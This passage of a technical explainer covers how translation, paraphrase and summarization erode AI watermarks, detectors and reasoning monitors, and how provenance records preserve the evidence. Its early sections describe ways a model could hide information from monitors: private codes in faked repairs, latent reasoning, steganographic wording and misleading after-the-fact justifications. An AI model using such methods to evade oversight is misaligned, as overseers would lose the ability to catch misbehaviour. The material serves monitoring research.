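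A model could in principle earn this reward with a private code, for example by writing "blue" before every faked repair. To discourage this, the training penalizes changes to the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. It also focuses on the least informative traces. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

The table shows results for one penalty setting. "Savings kept" is the share of the original reduction in reasoning length that remained after the repair.

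| Test | Score before shortening | After shortening | Loss recovered | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, the model regained more than half of the score it had lost while giving up only a fifth of the reduction in length, which is encouraging. Recovery was probably best there because both the shortening and the repair used science questions. Looser limits on how far the model could change recovered more of the score on two of the three tests but made the reasoning longer.

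The average drops in score are small on a scale of 4, but they can hide a few traces that lost most of their content. Anwar and colleagues therefore also measured the loss using the worst of four traces for each question, and the repair recovered 60.8% of it on the science test.

The ratings measure whether a trace explains the answer to an exam question, not how often a monitor would miss misbehavior. In separate tests on models with unshortened reasoning, the same training helped monitors predict unsafe behavior on three benchmarks. But the training affects only what a model writes afterward and cannot add missing steps to old logs.

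### Reasoning in internal states

A model can save more by not writing out its reasoning at all. In latent reasoning, the model feeds a list of internal numbers back into itself at each step instead of choosing a word, and writes only the answer. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a frontier model that works entirely this way, but some research models do.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much a monitor can recover by turning those numbers back into words. They compared ordinary written reasoning with two kinds of latent reasoning in versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model. The monitor had to detect whether a hint, such as a user saying "I think the answer is 1020", had changed the model's answer.

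The hints were always correct, so it was impossible to tell from a right answer alone whether the model had solved the problem or copied the hint. The researchers trained the models to use the hints because some barely used them at first. After this training, one of the latent models answered 54.4% of mathematics problems correctly without a hint and 94.5% with one.

The researchers used two tools to produce readable text. One lists the words that best match each internal state. The other is a decoder, trained together with one of the latent models to write out each reasoning step. The researchers then trained language models to use this text to detect reliance on hints.

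The recovered text made up for the missing written reasoning in mathematics but not in everyday question answering, probably because the steps of a calculation determine its result. If the steps lead to 58 and the model answers 60, the answer must have come from somewhere else. A question about everyday life usually has several plausible lines of reasoning that support the same answer, so a model can copy a hint without any visible contradiction.

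The recovered text was also less reliable in question answering when the questions came from an unfamiliar collection. A probe that read the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor across both tasks and all kinds of reasoning. This suggests the models kept the evidence internally even when the text did not show it. The experiment tested one simple behavior in models with only a billion parameters, so recovering more complicated reasoning from a large model could be much harder.

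### Paraphrase as a test for hidden meaning

Researchers also paraphrase reasoning on purpose, to test whether it contains hidden information. In theory, a model could encode information in its choice or order of words, a practice known as steganography, and use it to reach its answer. A monitor would see only harmless-looking text.

Davies and Bearman describe a test in which a program rewords a model's reasoning but keeps its apparent meaning, and researchers check whether the model's performance drops. Rewording should remove a hidden code just as it removes a watermark. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly from its own reasoning and 79% from a paraphrase, the plain meaning seems to contain nearly everything the model uses. If accuracy instead falls to 60%, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

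Accuracy may also drop because the paraphrase lost a number or made a condition vague. One way to check is to have an unrelated model answer the questions from both versions. If its accuracy falls just as much, the paraphrase probably damaged the plain meaning.

A model can also pass this test with reasoning that misleads a monitor. If it settles on an answer first and then writes a justification, rewording the justification does not change the answer, which never depended on it. In other cases, the model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words do not describe that computation. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend a set of tests. Hints can reveal justifications written after the fact, and deleting or altering parts of the reasoning can show whether the answer depends on their content.

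### Newer models write down less

In a personal note on *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor judged that overseers could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, for example by reading their reasoning. In its tests of unreleased frontier models, UK AISI has since tracked the properties that make this possible. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

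Developers have reported similar trends. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models. OpenAI explained in the model's system card, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, that the reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehavior. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained legible and informative.

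OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects the trend to ordinary progress in AI. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out any reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

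If that happens, monitors will have to rely more on the record of what agents did, including the tool outputs that agent software now clears to save space.

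## Measuring how much evidence a transformation destroys

The experiments described so far used different texts, thresholds and amounts of editing, so an operator cannot look up how translation or compression will affect a particular detector. To measure the effect, the operator needs items of known origin and a processed copy of each.

### Building the test

A test should put the material through the same operations it undergoes in practice. The analyst's market report went through a translation program and into a German document, so a test for that firm would use the same program at its usual settings and the same file format. Testing with a paraphrasing model from a research paper instead would measure a different loss.

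The tester applies these operations to real cases, such as texts that the model wrote, and to innocent ones, such as texts that people wrote. Without processed innocent cases, the tester cannot tell whether a detector still finds the watermark after translation into German or gives all German text higher scores. The innocent group usually has to be larger, because false alarms are rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, 1,000 human texts produce about ten alarms, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 texts, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

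The next step is to check that the processed items still mean the same thing. If typing errors turn a malicious request into nonsense, a detector that ignores it has made no mistake. David and colleagues used a language model to check this for their typing errors. Whoever judges the meaning should not see the detector's scores. A tester who looks for changed meanings only among the missed items will explain away some real losses.

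The threshold stays where the operator set it on clean material. In daily use, operators rarely know which items have been processed, so they have to use one threshold for all of them. Wang and Li used human texts held out from the evaluation to set their thresholds, then left them unchanged and reported the resulting false positive rates.

Scoring the unprocessed items twice also helps. Khatri, who studied rounding errors, recommends separating numerical noise from changes in the input. If three of 1,000 verdicts change between two runs on identical items, the tester cannot attribute a change of that size to translation.

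### Comparing each item with its processed copy

Suppose a test on 1,000 real cases gives the following results. The numbers are invented but resemble those for the probe under typing errors.

| | Caught after processing | Missed after processing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before | 845 | 125 | 970 |
| Missed before | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The TPR falls from 97% to 85%, a loss of 12 percentage points. To find the margin of error, let b be the number of items caught only before, c the number caught only after, and n the total:

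loss = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here the standard error is √(130 − 14.4) / 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives a loss of 12 points, plus or minus 2.1. If the tester had used different sets of 1,000 texts before and after processing, the margin would be about 2.5 points. Both margins assume that the texts are independent. If the 1,000 texts were generated from only 50 prompts, the uncertainty would be greater than the formula gives.

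The paired results also limit how much of the loss could be due to changed meaning. If the judges decide that 50 of the 1,000 items changed meaning, at least 75 of the 125 lost items were lost for another reason.

The five items caught only after processing don't contradict the data-processing inequality. Their scores may have been just below the threshold and risen above it by chance, or the processing may have removed something the detector handled badly.

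The innocent cases need the same comparison. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 human essays before proofreading and 100 afterwards, but only 60 essays are in both groups. The false positive rate is 1% each time, yet proofreading has put 40 writers under suspicion and cleared 40 others.

### What AUROC and average accuracy leave out

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the TPR against the FPR:

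AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(f) df

where f is the false positive rate. An operator who tolerates 1% false alarms uses only the far left of this curve, a strip one hundredth as wide as the whole. Even if detection throughout that strip fell from 100% to zero, this would lower AUROC by at most 0.01.

Average accuracy can hide a loss because real cases are often rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages are malicious, missing another 120 of them lowers accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points. Gains also offset losses. The change in accuracy on the 1,000 real cases depends on the difference between b and c, while the number of changed verdicts is their sum. This is why average accuracy hid most of the changes in Khatri's experiments.

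The tester can avoid both problems by reporting item-by-item results in two tables, one for real cases and one for innocent cases, and stating the false positive rate used to set the threshold.

### Refitting the detector

To find out how much of the loss is due to misread evidence, the tester retrains the detector on some of the processed items and tests it on the others. In the example above, suppose the retrained detector catches 94% of the processed cases with the same 1% false-alarm rate. Then at least nine of the 12 lost points were due to misread evidence. The other three may be due to destroyed evidence, or a better detector might recover them.

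This uncertainty follows from a limit on all detectors:

TPR − FPR ≤ D

D is the total variation distance between the distributions of processed real cases and processed innocent ones. It is 0 if the two groups are statistically identical and 1 if a perfect detector could always separate them. The retrained detector has a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 1%, so D is at least 0.93. If a detector does poorly, however, D could still be high, because the detector may be a bad one. To conclude that evidence is destroyed, the tester has to know how the operation works, for instance that a screenshot never copies a file's metadata.

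The choice of repair can considerably change the estimate of how much evidence a transformation destroys. In tests by David and colleagues, a retrained probe lost about six times as many detections to typing errors as a probe that read a few tokens later. A tester who had tried only retraining would have overestimated how much evidence the errors destroyed.

Watermark detectors can leave evidence unused even in unedited text. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) describes a detector, TextOrca, that also works on texts marked by another watermark, TextSeal, and caught more of those texts than TextSeal's official detector did. The tester should therefore also run a refitted detector on unprocessed text. Otherwise, the tester can mistake a general improvement in detection for recovery of evidence lost in processing.

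### What the loss means for an unflagged text

The effect on daily use depends on how much of the material has gone through the operation. Suppose a detector catches 97% of clean AI texts and 35% of paraphrased ones, and 40% of the AI texts it receives are paraphrased. The overall TPR is

0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 35% ≈ 72%

Suppose half of all texts come from AI and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, paraphrased or not. Out of 1,000 paraphrased texts, 139 AI texts and 495 human texts then pass unflagged, so an unflagged text has about a 22% chance (139 out of 634) of being AI-made. An operator who relied on the detection rate for unparaphrased text would estimate 3%.

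These inputs are illustrative. The table shows how the result changes with the share of AI texts that someone has paraphrased.

| AI texts paraphrased | Overall TPR | Chance that an unflagged text is AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 91% | 9% |
| 40% | 72% | 22% |
| 70% | 54% | 32% |
| 100% | 35% | 40% |

Positive results remain almost as reliable. When 40% of the AI texts are paraphrased, about 98.6% of flagged texts are AI-made, compared with 99.0% without paraphrasing. Paraphrasing mainly makes the detector less reliable for clearing a text of suspicion. If a fact-checker knows that a particular text was paraphrased, the last row applies, however rare paraphrasing is in general.

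Little published data exists for the first column. David and colleagues cite an estimate for typing errors, but it covers what users type, not what happens later to a model's answers. There seem to be no comparable figures for how often people paraphrase, translate or compress AI output.

An operator can estimate the share of AI texts that are paraphrased locally by tracing the history of a random sample of AI texts. If 400 of 1,000 sampled texts are paraphrased, the true share is probably between 37% and 43%. The chance that an unflagged text is AI-made is then between 21% and 23%, which is precise enough for most decisions. It is harder to find AI texts for the sample without relying on the detector, which misses paraphrased ones more often.

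### How the loss grows with the amount of editing

Testing a transformation at one strength reveals little about its effects at other strengths. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that text watermarking still has significant limitations, and its own tests clearly show them.

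*AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced a tenth or a quarter of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms and measured how many of the texts the detector still caught.

| Words replaced | Detection rate in OpenAI's test | Detection rate from the dilution formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 92% |
| 5% | not reported | 81% |
| 10% | 66% | 65% |
| 15% | not reported | 49% |
| 25% | 17% | 23% |

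The last column assumes that the false positive rate is 1%, that scores are normally distributed, and that each score depends on three words. Assuming three words gives a good fit, but textGrain may work differently. The formula helps explain the shape of the curve. Each edit lowers the z-score slightly, and the detection rate drops fastest when the average score is close to the threshold.

Longer texts start further above the threshold, so the same edits are less likely to prevent detection. By the square-root rule for z, a 1,600-token text with a quarter of its words replaced would have about a 66% chance of detection, the same as a 400-token text with a tenth replaced. A useful test therefore covers several text lengths and several amounts of editing.

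Some scores need a correction before they go on such a curve. *MCL watermarking LLM generated text with Markov chains* describes a watermark that sorts words into S groups and allows only k of them at each step. If an editor changes a share δ of the words, the expected score is

E[φ] = (1 − δ)² + k · δ(2 − δ) / S

The first term covers pairs of neighboring words that the editor left unchanged, and the second covers changed pairs that fit the pattern by chance. When three of the seven groups are allowed, the score falls from 1 to 0.75 if a quarter of the words change, and levels off at about 0.43 if all of them do. At that point no evidence remains, although a reader might take the score to mean that 43% of the watermark survived.

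The tester should also measure how much of the text actually changed, because editing programs may change more or less of it than they are told to, as the models that polished Arabic articles did. The tester should plot a separate curve for each operation, since replacing scattered words with synonyms damages a watermark more than a paraphrase that keeps some phrases whole.

### Why losses from successive steps don't multiply

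Material often goes through several operations, and testing each one separately and multiplying the detection rates can greatly understate the loss. Suppose a watermarked text starts with an average z-score of 6, and each of three successive rewrites reduces the average score by 30%. The average falls to 4.2, then 2.9, then 2.1. With a threshold of 2.33, the detection rate falls to 97%, then 73%, then 39%. A tester who measured only the first rewrite and cubed its 97% detection rate would expect 91% after all three.

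The first rewrite seems harmless because it weakens the signal but leaves it above the detection threshold. Later rewrites don't remove a larger share of the signal, but they start from a weaker one and can push it below the threshold.

Multiplying can also overstate the loss when two steps destroy the same evidence. For example, a second screenshot cannot remove metadata that the first one left out. Effects inside a model can overlap too. David and colleagues found that two typos together had 1.6 to 2.0 times the effect of one on the activations they measured, depending on how far apart the typos were.

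The order of the steps also matters. A translated text that Claude then rewrites carries Claude's mark, but translating Claude's rewrite with another program will probably remove it.

The safest approach is to run the whole sequence in its usual order and record the result for each item after every step. Multiplying the rates for each step works only if each rate counts just the items that the detector still caught after the previous step. Even then, the product leaves out items that become detectable again.

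### What the Code requires companies to test

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice must run similar tests. Measure 3.2 covers reliability, which means accuracy on unaltered content and how that accuracy varies with the content's length, size, diversity and meaning. Signatories must test their own marked output and other content, which may include output from other companies' systems. As far as possible, they must use test data that played no part in developing the AI system.

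Measure 3.3, on robustness, requires the same performance metrics after typical processing. The Code lists operations for different media together, so the table sorts them by medium.

| Group | Text | Images, sound and video |
|---|---|---|
| In-place modification | Replacing words, swapping in lookalike characters, changing file format | Adding or removing noise, filtering, compression, screenshots, voice enhancement, changing file format |
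| Desynchronization | Inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, translation cycles | Mirroring, cropping, scaling, rotation, changing aspect ratio, pitch shifting, time stretching |
| Analogue hole | Printing, scanning and character recognition | Printing and scanning, playing and re-recording sound, filming a screen |

Detection must also still work after local changes, such as blurring a face. The list is open-ended, but summarizing and one-way translation aren't on it. Watermarks survive round-trip translation much more easily than one-way translation, so a company could pass a test on translation cycles with a watermark that would be lost in the analyst's German report.

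The Code sets no numerical pass mark and does not specify how strong each operation should be. OpenAI could use the same experiment to report a detection rate of 66%, with a tenth of the words replaced, or 17%, with a quarter replaced.

The definitions could also cause confusion. The Code's glossary describes the error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated. Read literally, that covers only false alarms, while paraphrase and translation mostly cause misses. A European Commission (2026) study published in May used "effectiveness" to mean how well a technique identifies AI-generated text. In the Code, effectiveness means that people can access and understand the results, and it has no quantitative metric.

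Under Measure 4.2, signatories must test before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards, in conditions that represent real use. Until recognized benchmarks exist, they rely on internal benchmarks and industry best practice. The Code refers to future benchmarks endorsed by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the AI Act, but the Office does not seem to have announced any endorsement by early December 2026. Signatories may bring in independent experts, and authorities can request the documentation, but these measures do not require signatories to publish their results.

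Companies' published results are hard to compare because the tests used different text lengths and false positive targets. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones at a target false positive rate of 1%, with substantially lower detection rates for mathematics. Mistral reported detecting 91% to 95% of 256-token texts at a target of 0.1%. If scores follow a bell curve, a detector that catches 80% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1% catches only about 53% at 0.1%.

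OpenAI also found that its watermark, textGrain, matched or exceeded every alternative it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for those comparisons. Mistral found that its own watermark did better than both textGrain and SynthID-Text.

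## Arranging a system so that the evidence survives

Translation has removed nearly all of the watermark from the German market report, so a better detector would hardly help the fact-checker. But the firm could have kept Claude's English answer, which still had the watermark. An article from Adobe (2026) contrasts detection, which means trying to reconstruct a text's history from the finished product, with provenance, which means recording each step as it happens. If a model wrote 70% of a first draft and an editor kept 15% of those words, a record made along the way can show both figures, which a detector cannot recover from the published text alone.

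### One report from answer to publication

Suppose the firm writes another report of the same kind and plans for the evidence this time.

| Step | What happens to the evidence | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes the English answer | The watermark is readable | Save the answer and the prompt, and run the detector if the firm has access |
| A program translates it into German | Translation removes nearly all of the watermark | Save the translation with a link to the English answer |
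| A colleague edits the German text | The style changes, and the text moves further from the original | Save the edited version and record who changed it |
| Software converts the document to a PDF | The new file has a different hash, so an old label no longer fits | Sign a new label that points to the previous version |
| The firm publishes the PDF and a web page | Readers' screenshots and copied passages leave the label behind | Keep the signed record on a server where readers can find it |

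The first row matters most because the firm can't recover a lost English answer by asking Claude again, since Claude would probably word it differently. If the firm forgets to sign the PDF, it can still sign it the next day.

### Reading the evidence before it changes

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code must let people download a detection result as a digitally signed file containing a hash of the submitted text, a timestamp and an identifier for the detector. The firm could check the English answer before translating it and attach the signed result to the German report. The fact-checker would then have Anthropic's confirmation that a particular English text carried its watermark.

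The firm must still keep that text. The Code requires companies to delete submitted content right after the check, so Anthropic would have no copy, and nobody can recover the text from a hash.

The check takes little work, but the firm may not be able to run it, because Anthropic gives access to the detector only to select enterprises that need it to meet their own duties under the AI Act. A firm without access can save the answer so the fact-checker can test it later.

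Operators of AI agents can run the monitor on the raw reasoning before any software summarizes it. This takes more computation than monitoring the summary, because the raw reasoning can be several times as long.

### Linking every version to the original

Saved versions are more useful if the firm can show that nobody has changed them since. It can do this with a chain of hashes:

r_k = H(file_k, step_k, r_{k−1})

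Here H is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, file_k is version k of the document, and step_k describes how the firm produced it. The value r₁ covers the English answer, and r₂ covers the German translation, the name of the translation program and r₁. If someone alters one word of the English answer, r₁ no longer matches, and neither does any later value. An outside service can sign and date the latest value so that the firm can't secretly rebuild the whole chain.

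Intermediate links are worth recording. *OriginBlame* (2026), a tool that traces AI training data to its sources, uses SHA-256 hashes but stores only the direct link from source to final output. For the market report, a direct link would connect the published text to Claude's answer but would not show an investigator whether the translation program or the editor had introduced a wrong figure.

The chain does not prove that Claude wrote the first version, since an employee could have typed it. The watermark in the saved answer is evidence that Claude did, which is another reason to keep the exact text.

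Software should record the links between its outputs and their sources as it works, because reconstructing them later is unreliable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which a language model had to identify the passages that supported an answer. Given only the passages it had selected, the same model failed to reproduce the answer about half the time.

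For a system that looks up documents before it responds, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording the prompt, the retrieved passages, the prompt template and the model's configuration. An agent's record also needs the raw reasoning and the tool outputs that compaction would discard.

### Renewing labels and watermarks

When the firm converts the edited document to a PDF, its software can sign a new Content Credential that identifies the earlier file. Under guidance from C2PA, the coalition that maintains the standard, the Word document would be the PDF's parent, while a video assembled from several clips would list each clip as a component.

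A later program can also add a new credential after an earlier program has dropped the original. According to C2PA (2025), people can still trust such a file based on its latest signer. That trust extends only to what the signer knows. If the firm signs the PDF without mentioning Claude, readers learn that the firm stands behind the document but nothing about the English answer.

Renewing a watermark is harder than renewing a label. A separate program can re-mark text only by rewording it, so the best time to add a new mark is while the translation program is generating the text. For images, sound and video, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that detection errors increase if too many programs watermark the same file. It therefore makes sense to renew a file's label after every step but its watermark only when processing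 has weakened it.

Signatures can also expose the people who sign, such as a photographer who documents abuses. Microsoft is exploring signatures that protect their identity, from pseudonyms to stronger forms of anonymity.

### Exact hashes and fingerprints

Someone who finds a resized chart from the report can't look it up by its exact hash, because resizing changes the file and gives it a completely different hash. A fingerprint changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. A simple one divides the picture into an 8 × 8 grid and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Resizing might flip two or three of the 64 bits, so the search accepts any stored fingerprint that differs by only a few bits.

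How many differences to accept depends on the size of the database. If the fingerprints of unrelated pictures were random, a search of ten billion pictures would find on average 0.05 false matches if it allowed up to six bits to differ, and about 100 if it allowed up to ten. Real pictures resemble one another more than random patterns do, so the true numbers would be higher.

The standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, uses the exact hash to tie a credential to one unaltered file. A fingerprint or watermark can lead from an altered copy to a credential stored on a server, but the standard forbids using either in place of the exact hash. C2PA also recommends storing credentials on a server for formats that can't hold them, such as plain text, and this would cover the firm's web page.

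Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could conclude about a file that started with a credential, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. Of 60 possible combinations of results, 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of these, the file still had a valid credential. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored credential whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence.

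These counts cover the possible outcomes, not how often each occurs, but they show what to expect for the resized chart. Its hash can't match, so even a successful search gives only a lead, which a person has to confirm by comparing the two pictures. The database must store pictures as well as fingerprints, which adds to its cost. The operator will also need the originals to compute new fingerprints if it later changes the fingerprint method.

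### Searching a log for paraphrased text

A company can also save every text its model writes and search this log for whatever someone submits. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested this on paraphrases. Their better search method, BM25, looks for log entries that share words with the submitted text and gives rare words more weight. The detector then scores the best match:

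overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in the submitted text + words in the log entry)

If a 300-word answer and its 300-word paraphrase share 180 words, the overlap is 0.6. The detector flags the text if the overlap exceeds a threshold.

Paraphrasing does less damage to this search than to a watermark because word order doesn't affect the search. Rewriters usually keep names, numbers and technical terms, which are often the rare words that help the search most.

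Krishna and colleagues used a program called Dipper to heavily paraphrase 300-token answers to questions. They then tried to detect the paraphrases by searching a log of 3,000 answers with BM25, a method that compares words. At a false positive rate of 1%, the search detected 97.8% of the paraphrases of answers by GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, while a green-list watermark detector caught 55.8%. When the log also held two other models' answers to the same questions, BM25 still detected 95.2%. A search that compared meanings detected only 75.4%, probably because different answers to the same question have similar meanings.

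A larger log contains more entries that could match a human text by chance. If each entry has a probability q of falsely matching, and the entries are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N entries is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If a human text has a one in 100 million chance of falsely matching any given log entry, a log of one million entries will falsely match 1% of human texts, and a log of 15 million will falsely match 14%. To keep the rate at 1% as the log grows, the operator has to raise the similarity threshold and will miss more paraphrases.

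Krishna and colleagues measured how a larger log affects detection by growing it from one million to 15 million entries while keeping the false positive rate at 1%. Detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for book-style text and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia-style text. The drop may be larger for Wikipedia-style text because encyclopedia articles on similar subjects share a lot of wording.

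Commercial logs would be far larger. At five million requests a day, which the researchers considered conservative in 2023, a log would gain almost two billion entries a year. They suggest limiting each search to the period when someone probably generated the text. A two-week search would cover about 70 million entries, still nearly five times the largest log they tested.

Short and repeatedly rewritten texts are harder to find. In a log of two million entries, the search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, and detection improved with length only up to about 50 words. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a 75% drop in detection accuracy after five rounds of paraphrasing. A German report shares few words with an English log entry, so the search software would have to translate the report back into English or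 compare meanings across languages.

### Objections to keeping logs

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping a model's output. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's output, about a trillion tokens, would take up 5 terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. Usage has grown since, but a large company could manage even 100 times as much text. At the same 5 bytes per token, an agent session of 900,000 tokens would take up 4.5 megabytes. Searching costs more than storing, because the company has to keep a huge index up to date and answer queries quickly.

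Privacy is a much stronger objection. Answers often repeat personal details from the prompt, and a stranger could submit a guess to the search service and learn whether it matches any user's answer. Krishna and colleagues suggest admitting only trusted users, limiting the number of searches and returning only yes or no. For stored credentials, C2PA recommends that creators remain able to redact or remove their records.

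The Code addresses these concerns in Sub-measure 1.1.3, which makes logging and fingerprinting optional. A company can't meet the Code's quality requirements with these methods alone. The sub-measure suggests logs for text and fingerprints for sound and images. A company that uses either may keep only output data for this purpose, and must delete logged output once it has served that purpose. Users must have control over what the company logs and how long it keeps the logs. The sub-measure doesn't generally commit companies to keeping prompts.

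These limits are reasonable, but they weaken the evidence. If 30% of users opted out and the search found 97% of the remaining texts, it would find only 68% overall. A log without prompts also can't show who composed a text. When Claude corrects two commas in a person's essay, a later search for the essay will find an almost perfect match in Claude's output, but the log leaves out the prompt that contained the person's draft.

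False matches can also arise when a model repeats a well-known text from its training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues propose also searching the training data, which would identify many of these cases.

Another objection is that outsiders depend on the provider. Only the provider can search its log, which covers only its own models, and people who run open models on their own computers may leave no central record. The Code offers some protection for detectors in general. A company that replaces a detector must make sure the new one can still read old marks, and a company that stops offering its own detector without a replacement must give that detector to the authorities.

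The firm can reduce this dependence by keeping its own record of the market report, including the prompt. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping automatic logs from high-risk AI systems, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the EU has postponed the logging duty until 2 December 2027. People may well ask about a market report more than six months later, so a firm that expects such questions should keep the record longer.

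### Combining signals that fail in different ways

Several signals are more useful than one if no single operation removes them all. Translating the firm's report removes its watermark but leaves the record on the firm's server intact. Deleting that record doesn't affect the label in the PDF. A screenshot loses the label, but software can extract the text from the image and search for it in a log.

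Flagging a text when either of two detectors flags it raises the false positive rate, as trying several tokenizers does. The operator can limit this by setting a stricter threshold for each detector or by combining their scores before deciding. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) combined a watermark detector with one that needs no watermark. In a test on text from Gemma-7B, a small open model, the combinations fairly consistently did better than either detector alone, regardless of text length.

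However, a combined score can mislead after translation. If a developer fits the formula only to unedited texts, the formula will count a missing watermark as strong evidence of a human author. The developer should include translated texts in the fitting, or leave out the watermark score when the operator knows the text is a translation.

### Test items that reveal a silent loss

A system can lose a signal without anyone noticing, for instance when a software update starts shrinking images. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that overseers do not routinely track many of the properties they rely on. Operators can reduce this risk by regularly sending items with a known signal through the system and checking that it survives.

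Suppose a publisher sends 20 watermarked pictures through its website software every day, and its detector normally finds 90% of the marks. The publisher sets an alarm for any day when the detector finds 14 or fewer. Chance alone will set off the alarm on about 1% of days, or about four times a year. If a software update cuts the detection rate to 60%, the alarm has an 87% chance of going off the same day and a 98% chance of going off within two days.

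The test items have to take the same route as ordinary material, and the publisher must remove them before readers see them. Including some unmarked pictures would reveal software that creates false marks. An operator of AI agents could similarly run a made-up reasoning trace containing a telltale sentence through the summarizer and check whether the monitor still flags it. Test items can't reveal losses that happen outside the system, such as those caused by readers' screenshots.

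### Wording the result

Krishna and colleagues' detector returns a plain yes or no, which protects privacy but hides the difference between a human text and a lost match. A report to a reader should treat a missing signal as unknown origin and list the processing that the material has gone through. For the first German report, the fact-checker could write:

> We found no Claude watermark. A program translated this text from English, which usually removes the watermark. We do not know whether Claude wrote the original.

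If the fact-checker does not know the text's history, they should state that in the report too. If the operator has measured how often the detector works after the same processing, it can add that rate so readers can judge how much weight to give the missing signal.

A check that couldn't be completed needs different wording from a check that found nothing. Young and colleagues list separate outcomes for a watermark that the software can't detect and a watermark service that it can't reach. In the second case, trying again later may settle the question.

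One recommendation is to show the public only high-confidence results and reserve weaker ones, such as a possible fingerprint match, for investigators. This prevents people from reading too much into a weak match. But if a page shows nothing, readers may assume that no AI was involved. Displaying "origin unknown" avoids that without revealing the weak match.

Positive results need care as well, since Claude's mark can come from proofreading or translation. If the firm had saved the English answer and the fact-checker found the watermark there, the report could read:

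> A program translated this report from English text that Claude probably wrote or processed. According to the firm's records, an employee then edited the German version.
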